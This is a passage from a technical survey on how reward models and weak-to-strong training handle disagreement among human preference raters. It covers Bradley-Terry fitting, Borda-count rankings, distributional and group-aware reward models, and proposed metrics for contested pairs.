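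Afzali and colleagues changed the teacher's training data from an even mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness pairs to 80% helpfulness and 20% harmlessness. The student's win rate rose by 3.5 points on helpfulness and fell by 4.4 points on harmlessness, despite the confidence weights. The experiment varied the balance between two kinds of data, not two groups of people, but a small group's preferences could lose influence in the same way.

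Such a loss is hard to notice when the judge is a reward model, because the judge has also learned from pooled preferences and tends to reward the majority's taste. If 70% of people like detailed answers, the judge will probably favor a chatbot that always gives them, and the other 30% will have little effect on the score. A small model's labels may do well because the small model and the judge have both averaged over people, even if the labels correct few mistakes. GPT-4 is a partial check because it is a different model, but it also applies one standard to everyone.

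*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gives a reason to doubt these judges. Reward models from the Skywork family, which Afzali and colleagues used to score most of their chatbots, predicted participants' strong preferences only 59% of the time, while a simple model trained on other participants' choices reached 73%. The Skywork models therefore missed a pattern that people shared, so unpredictable raters don't explain all of their errors.

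The objection is limited because a chatbot trained directly on human labels also learns to favor what most raters prefer. Replacing those labels with a small model's may strengthen this existing tendency.

### Returning to the raters who disagreed

The two explanations predict different results when the same person is asked again. Suppose three of four raters choose answer A and one chooses B, and researchers ask the dissenter again a few weeks later. If all four share the same underlying preference but choose against it 20% of the time, the dissenter should switch to A about 76% of the time. If the dissenter has a stable preference for B and chooses against it at the same rate, the switch should happen only 20% of the time.

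Fifty such repeats would give a standard error of about 6 or 7 points, small enough to separate these two cases. A rate near 50% could come from people with no preference or from a mixture of slips and stable tastes. Asking each person several times would help distinguish these explanations.

The chatbots need a similar test. Researchers could train one student on a small model's labels and another on the human labels, then have the original raters compare the two students' answers to new prompts. They would report results separately for raters who had repeatedly been in the minority, since anyone can dissent once by accident. These raters should like the small model's student as much as other raters do if its labels mostly left out mistakes, but less if they left out the minority's real preferences, even when a reward model scores that student above the other.

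## How reward models treat divided raters

Researchers can ask a dissenting rater again only if someone recorded who gave each label. Standard reward-model training does not use that information even when a dataset contains it. It pools everyone's choices and fits one score per answer, so raters who disagree with each other can produce the same reward model as raters who are each undecided.

### One score for a mixed group

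Suppose that 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. The Bradley-Terry model fits this share when

σ(a − b) = 0.6, which gives a − b = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41.

The difference in reward would also be 0.41 if every rater leaned slightly toward A and chose it 60% of the time. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* proves that the usual loss pulls the model's probability for each pair toward the overall share of choices that favored each response, whatever produced that share.

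The model cannot always match those shares, because differences between scores add up. If it scores A 0.41 above B (a 60% preference) and B 2.20 above C (a 90% preference), it must score A 2.61 above C, which corresponds to a 93% preference. But the 40% of raters who prefer B to A may also prefer C to A, in which case only 60% choose A over C. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that one Bradley-Terry model cannot in general represent a mixture of several types of people, even if each type follows its own Bradley-Terry model.

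### What repeated labels add

In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) work out what different kinds of labels can reveal about a pair of options, A and B. Each choice of A counts as +1 and each choice of B as −1, and a rater's position is their average over many repeats. The mean position, μ, shows which way the group leans. The variance of the positions, τ, measures lasting disagreement between raters. A third quantity, α, is the share of judgments in which a rater has no preference but has to choose anyway.

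Single anonymous labels reveal only μ. With a 60–40 split, μ is 0.2, and τ could be anything from 0, if every rater leans slightly toward A, to 0.96, if every rater has a firm preference. Collecting more labels of the same kind would never narrow this range. Letting raters declare a tie or abstain reveals α, and asking the same raters twice reveals τ, because

disagreement between raters − disagreement with one's own earlier answer = τ / 2.

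In the 60–40 example, two different raters disagree 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time, whatever the cause of the split. If every rater picks A 60% of the time, each rater also contradicts their own earlier answer 48% of the time, so the gap between the two rates is zero. If 60% of raters always pick A and the rest always pick B, no rater contradicts themselves, so the gap is 0.48 and τ is 0.96.

In the offensive-language experiment by Abercrombie and colleagues, this gap was 6.1 points, so the average τ was about 0.12. This estimate, unlike the earlier one from the same data, does not assume all raters are equally consistent. But τ also includes differences in how carefully raters judge. If half the raters always choose A and the rest toss a coin, τ is 0.25, although nobody has a stable preference for B.

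Estimating the average τ of a dataset takes only a few labels per pair because errors on individual pairs cancel out, but classifying each pair takes many more. Saravanan and colleagues' simulations used 512 single labels per pair, plus up to 64 repeats and 64 labels with the option to abstain. MultiPref has four labels per pair.

Response times can partly replace repeated judgments. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) shows that choices and response times together can identify a mixed group's average preference, which choices alone cannot. The proof assumes that all raters need the same amount of evidence before they choose, though the paper notes that real raters may differ in this.

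### Why training follows the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when raters disagree, a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry method ranks answers by Borda count. In voting theory, an answer's Borda count is its average share of the vote against the alternatives. The theorem assumes unlimited data, a model flexible enough to give every answer any score, and equally frequent comparisons of all pairs.

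The ranking can differ from one based on how much raters gain from each answer on average. The following example uses numbers from one of their proofs.

| Answer | Benefit to 60% of raters | Benefit to 30% | Benefit to 10% | Average benefit | Average vote share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 60% |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 65% |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 25% |

Answer A has the highest average benefit and beats both B and C by 60% to 40%. But B beats C by 90% to 10%, so B has the highest average vote share and the reward model gives it the highest score. The fitted scores would predict that only 46% of raters prefer A to B, when 60% do.

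On this pair, a reward model with unlimited gold labels would choose the minority's answer. A model that ranked the answers A, B, C would match the majority on every pair, so the error comes from how training combines the comparisons. The ceiling model in a weak-to-strong experiment has the same problem, so it may be less accurate than the best model that gives each answer a single score.

Ordinary noise is less harmful than structured disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda count and average benefit rank answers in the same order if raters' deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, under a mild further condition. When disagreement is structured, the two orders can differ. In their example, a college-admissions chatbot learns from students, most of whom have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a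 form of aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grants out, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts those who need the money.

Giving more weight to intense preferences would help in this case, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Choices alone also don't reveal intensity. If half the raters gain 3 points from B compared with A and the other half lose 1, the vote is tied and B is better on average. If half gain 1 and the other half lose 3, the vote is still tied, but B is worse on average.

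The ranking also depends on which other answers are in the dataset. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally large groups and three answers, where raising the third answer's share of the comparisons from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, even with unlimited data. The same raters could therefore produce different rankings in two datasets with different mixtures of answers, which may contribute to the poor transfer between datasets that Le and colleagues observed.

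### Two meanings of a teacher's 0.6

A student that learns from a teacher's soft labels has even less information than a model trained on raters' choices. When a teacher gives an answer a probability of 0.6, this may reflect a 60% preference among raters or the teacher's uncertainty about which answer is better.

In the earlier kettle example, raters were split 60 to 40, so a student that raised the teacher's 0.6 to 0.9 greatly understated their disagreement. But if two answers give different dates for a battle, and the teacher gives the correct one 0.6 because it lacks information about the date, raising the score to 0.9 makes it more accurate.

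The teacher and the student choose the same answer on both pairs, so neither change affects accuracy. Performance gap recovered (PGR) would therefore reflect neither the correction nor the loss.

Training the teacher on more gold labels can sometimes distinguish the two cases. If the 0.6 comes from too little training data, it should move toward 1 as the data grows, and teachers trained on different samples should disagree. If it reflects a real split among raters, it should stay near 0.6. But a small model may never learn the date of the battle, however many preference labels it receives, so a stable 0.6 does not prove that raters are divided.

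### Confident scores on contested pairs

Reward models often fail to represent the split between raters at all. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models with eight billion parameters on MultiPref, some on the combined label for each pair and others on every rater's label. They measured the average probability that each model gave to the answer it favored, where 0.5 would mean no preference.

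| Test pairs | Trained on combined labels | Trained on all labels |
|---|---|---|
| Raters agree on the better answer | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Most raters call a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Raters diverge | 0.80 | 0.66 |

Training on every label made the model less confident overall, but it was still about as confident on pairs that divided the raters as on pairs they agreed on. Both models were less confident when most raters called a tie, so they had learned something about when two answers were similar in quality.

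A model that predicted 1-to-5 ratings on HelpSteer2 did slightly better. Its scores for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points on pairs where raters agreed and 1.22 on pairs where they diverged. But the average was 1.34 on pairs where raters had strong preferences in opposite directions.

The features that divide raters probably also produce large differences in a reward model's scores. If slightly more than half of raters like long answers, the model may learn to add a little to the score for each extra sentence. An answer with 300 more words than the other answer then gets a much higher score, even though the raters who dislike long answers would firmly reject it.

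Language models used as judges behave similarly. When Zhang and colleagues used a standard judging prompt on MultiPref, the judge declared a winner on 74% of pairs where raters disagreed and 73% of pairs where they agreed. Evaluating a student with such a judge would therefore not reveal whether the student had erased a division between raters.

### Predicting a spread of scores

A distributional reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer. In the mean-and-variance version by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the score of answer A follows a normal distribution with mean μ_A and standard deviation σ_A. The probability that a rater prefers A to B is then

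P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Another version gives a probability to each of several fixed scores, so it can represent two separate groups of raters as two peaks.

The spread is meant to capture hidden context, meaning anything that influences a label but is missing from the model's input, such as the rater's identity or instructions. This spread should remain as the dataset grows, while uncertainty from limited data should shrink.

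However, the model can learn little about the spread from a single pair. The formula gives 60% when the means differ by 0.25 and the combined standard deviation is 1, and also when the means differ by 1 and the standard deviation is about 4. The model has to tell these cases apart by comparing each answer with others, or by generalizing from similar answers. An answer that divides people should lose some votes even to clearly worse alternatives.

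Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's data, where some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They calculated r², the share of the variation in predicted scores that the visible text explains. For the mean-and-variance model, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data, and 0.53 on the two combined without marking which was which, so the model had detected the conflict between the two sets of instructions.

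The researchers then used the spread to resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer to a safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. The version with fixed scores did so for 32.1%. Penalizing answers with a wide spread reduced that version's rate to 13.4% without making it less accurate on helpfulness.

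This penalty suits disagreements about safety better than disagreements about taste, because a chatbot that avoids every divisive answer would also avoid styles that many people love and others dislike.

### Detecting contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues made the spread easier to learn by using strength of preference. In their model, a difference of less than 0.5 between a rater's scores for two answers means a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 means a slight preference, and anything larger means a significant one. They trained the model to match the share of raters who gave each judgment. They also allowed the two scores to be correlated, since a rater who likes one answer will probably like a similar one too.

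Recording how strongly raters prefer an answer helps distinguish raters who see little difference from raters who are divided. Suppose the average difference between two answers is zero. If the standard deviation of the difference is 0.4, about 79% of raters will call a tie and almost none will have a significant preference. If it is 2, only 20% will call a tie and 45% will significantly prefer one answer or the other. A plain choice between A and B would give a 50–50 split in both cases.

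The researchers used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well different models detect contested pairs. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen pair with strongly diverging preferences as more contested than a randomly chosen pair without them, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers treated a smaller difference in score as a sign of disagreement for single-score models, and for mean-and-variance models they also counted a wider spread.

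| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, combined labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, earlier loss | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, new loss | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Predicted share of each 1-to-5 rating | not tested | not tested | 65.9% | 0.648 |

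The best distributional model beat the single-score models by about 0.16 AUROC on each dataset, with little or no loss of accuracy. At an AUROC of 0.648, however, the model still ranks the wrong pair as more contested about 35% of the time. Identifying contested pairs is also easier than predicting how raters divide on them.

The earlier loss, from Siththaranjan and colleagues, performed poorly here. In their own experiment on Anthropic's data, the same kind of model was 68.4% accurate on helpfulness, almost matching an ordinary reward model. The poor result here may therefore depend on the data or the training setup.

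*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) tests a distribution that can have several peaks. The model's predictions had multiple peaks more often on examples where repeated human ratings diverged more. This correlation is encouraging, but it does not establish that each predicted peak matches a real group of raters.

### Several reward models that vote

Developers can train several reward models that each have a definite preference, instead of giving each answer a range of scores. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) call such a set pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers A and B, the weighted share of models that prefer A equals the share of raters who do. If 60% of raters prefer A, models with 60% of the total weight should prefer it.

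Halpern and colleagues train the models one at a time. Each new model learns from the difference between the raters' votes and the votes of the models already in the set. They prove that the number of models needed for an average squared error of ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε, so a fairly small set can be a good approximation.

On four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two to four voting models predicted how raters' votes split better than any single model that always gives its whole vote to one answer. This comparison favors the voting models because such a single model cannot represent a split. On a 60–40 pair, a model that votes for the majority's choice has a squared error of 0.4² = 0.16, while a Bradley-Terry model that gives a probability of 0.6 has no error. The experiment did not test whether the voting models predict the split better than a well-calibrated single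 model.

Each model ranks the answers consistently, so a developer can train a separate chatbot on each one. But the models don't necessarily correspond to real groups. Halpern and colleagues note that infinitely many mixtures of people can produce the same vote shares, so they aim only to reproduce the shares.

### Modeling raters and groups

If the data records who gave each label, a model can learn each rater's views. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani and colleagues, 2022) describes a model with a separate output for each rater. According to Parappan and Henao, the outputs share a text encoder, which turns the text into numbers, and the final prediction is the average of the outputs. If three outputs give A probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the average is 0.6, but the separate figures show that one rater firmly disagrees. The model has no output for a new rater, and it can learn little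 about a rater who labeled only a few texts.

Low-rank reward modeling needs fewer labels per person. As *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) explains, it learns a small number of shared reward functions and represents each rater as a set of weights on them:

rater's score = w₁ × first reward + w₂ × second reward + …

Suppose one reward measures detail and another measures warmth. Answer A scores 1 on detail and 0 on warmth, while B scores 0 on detail and 1 on warmth. A rater who gives detail a weight of 2 and warmth a weight of 0.5 prefers A, and one who gives them weights of −1 and 0.5 prefers B. In practice the model learns the rewards from raters' choices, so they might not have such clear meanings.

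*PEBS* (2026) addresses the shortage of labels with partial pooling, a standard statistical method that pulls each rater's estimate toward the group average, most strongly for raters with few labels. The paper argues that a single pooled model can have high overall accuracy but predict individual raters less well, because it fits an average rater who may not match anyone.

Predicting how individual raters would judge a text doesn't settle whose judgment should count. *Jury Learning* (Gordon et al., 2022) makes this an explicit decision by having a developer specify the makeup of a jury, such as the number of members from each group. A model predicts how raters who fit that description would judge the text, and their combined judgment becomes the output. Changing the jury can change the result without changing any individual prediction, so the factual question of what people would say is kept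 separate from the choice of whom to consult.

Parappan and Henao's 2026 method, MC-STL, predicts the judgments of groups with similar values. It represents each group as a learned list of numbers and adds this to the numbers that represent the text. For preference pairs, it then uses a modified Bradley-Terry formula,

P(A preferred to B) = σ((group's score for A − group's score for B) / u),

where the model learns a temperature u for each group. A lead of one point gives a probability of 0.73 when u is 1 and 0.62 when u is 2, so a higher temperature suits a group whose choices are less predictable. Temperature cannot reverse a preference. For that, the group's numbers must change the scores of the two answers by different amounts.

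The model is meant to be calibrated within each group. Among pairs where it predicts a 70% chance that a group will choose A, that group should choose A about 70% of the time. For tasks that label single texts, an extra loss term pushes the average prediction for each group toward that group's actual labels. The preference version lacks this term and relies on the group's numbers and temperature.

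Parappan and Henao measured calibration by fitting a line to observed frequencies against predicted probabilities, so a slope of 1 is ideal. On Anthropic's preference data, the slope averaged 1.13 across value groups for an ordinary model and 1.00 for their model, whose slope varied less between groups. Their model was 64% accurate, compared with 61% for the ordinary one. However, the value groups were made up of preference pairs rather than known people, so the experiment doesn't show that the model can predict how two groups of people would judge the same pair.

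Their results on DICES, a set of provocative chatbot conversations, provide better evidence about people, because the groups came from raters' backgrounds and about 60 raters judged each conversation. AUROC was 0.66 with majority labels, 0.70 with one output per rater and 0.76 with MC-STL. But the per-rater model averaged its outputs, while MC-STL could use the background of the rater whose label it was predicting. The comparison therefore shows that knowing a rater's background helps, but not that modeling groups works better than modeling individuals.

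### Following a stated preference

Even when users state what they want in the prompt, reward models often choose the wrong answer. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested 24 reward models on 1,097 tasks. Language models wrote four answers to each task, varying stylistic qualities such as formality, conciseness and technical detail, and then wrote a prompt to suit each answer. In one task, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop.

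The best model chose the right answer in 70% of comparisons between two answers, where chance is 50%. When models had to pick the best of four answers, where chance is 25%, the highest accuracy was 49%. Reward models evidently struggle to adapt to different preferences even without hidden context.

In Zhou and Li's test, the prompt states a user preference that makes one answer more suitable than the others, so the test does not involve divided human raters. That makes it a useful control for weak-to-strong training. A student that outperformed its teacher on this test would be correcting real errors, even though the task concerns style. If students gained much more on these prompts than on the same questions without a stated preference, missing information about the user would be a likely cause of their difficulty with the latter.

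### What a student could correct

When raters are divided, a student can still improve on its teacher by predicting the division better. The squared error that Halpern and colleagues use gives a suitable score:

error = average of (predicted share − actual share)².

The performance gap recovered (PGR) has a natural counterpart for this error,

gap recovered = (teacher's error − student's error) / (teacher's error − ceiling's error).

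Suppose all raters choose A on half of the pairs and 60% choose A on the other half. The table compares a teacher, two possible students and a ceiling model.

| Model | Prediction on settled pairs | Prediction on contested pairs | Average error | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.080 | 0% |
| Student that is confident everywhere | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.050 | 38% |
| Student that recognizes contested pairs | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.005 | 95% |
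| Ceiling | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.001 | 100% |

All four models choose A every time, so their accuracy is identical and ordinary PGR is undefined. The new score separates the two students. But the first student appears to recover 38% of the gap even though its error on contested pairs has risen from 0 to 0.09. Researchers should therefore report settled and contested pairs separately.

The exact share of the population that prefers each response is never known, because only a few people rate each pair. Halpern and colleagues show that this raises every model's expected measured error by the same amount. If a share p of the population prefers A and n raters vote, the amount for that pair is p(1 − p)/n, or 0.06 for a 60–40 split with four raters. It cancels when one model's error is subtracted from another's, so having few raters makes the gap recovered less precise but doesn't bias the differences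 used to calculate it.

Careless votes cause a more serious problem. If raters flip 16% of their choices at random, a pair on which they all prefer A will show an 84–16 split on average. The score then rewards a student for predicting 0.84, a number that reflects the raters' mistakes. Repeated labels would let researchers estimate how much of the split is likely to persist and adjust the target.

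A model can also predict the overall split perfectly while misjudging every group. Suppose 90% of one group and 10% of an equally large group prefer A. A prediction of 0.5 matches the overall share but is off by 0.4 for each group. When rater identities are available, the score should therefore use the error within each group. A simple average of these errors would count a small group as much as a large one. Reporting the worst group's error as well would show whether improving predictions for one group made predictions for another worse.

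To test this kind of correction, researchers could train a small model on gold labels from each group and have it predict how every group would judge new pairs. A large model would then train on those predictions, with the group named in its input, while a ceiling model would train on the groups' real choices. The large model could outperform the small one if it had learned more in pretraining about how members of each group judge answers. It might also rely on stereotypes of the group. Halpern and colleagues cite evidence that language models told to take a particular viewpoint often give inconsistent or overly stereotyped answers. Comparing the large model's predictions with the group's real votes would expose such mistakes.

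A brief literature search found no weak-to-strong experiment that scored students on groups' judgments or on the spread of judgments, though it could easily have missed one. Le and colleagues trained students on soft labels but measured accuracy against a single preferred answer. Community Alignment would be a good dataset for a first experiment, because many of its prompts have at least ten raters. With ten raters, the observed share on a 60–40 pair has a standard error of about 15 points. That is too large to judge a prediction on one pair but small enough to compare models across many pairs.
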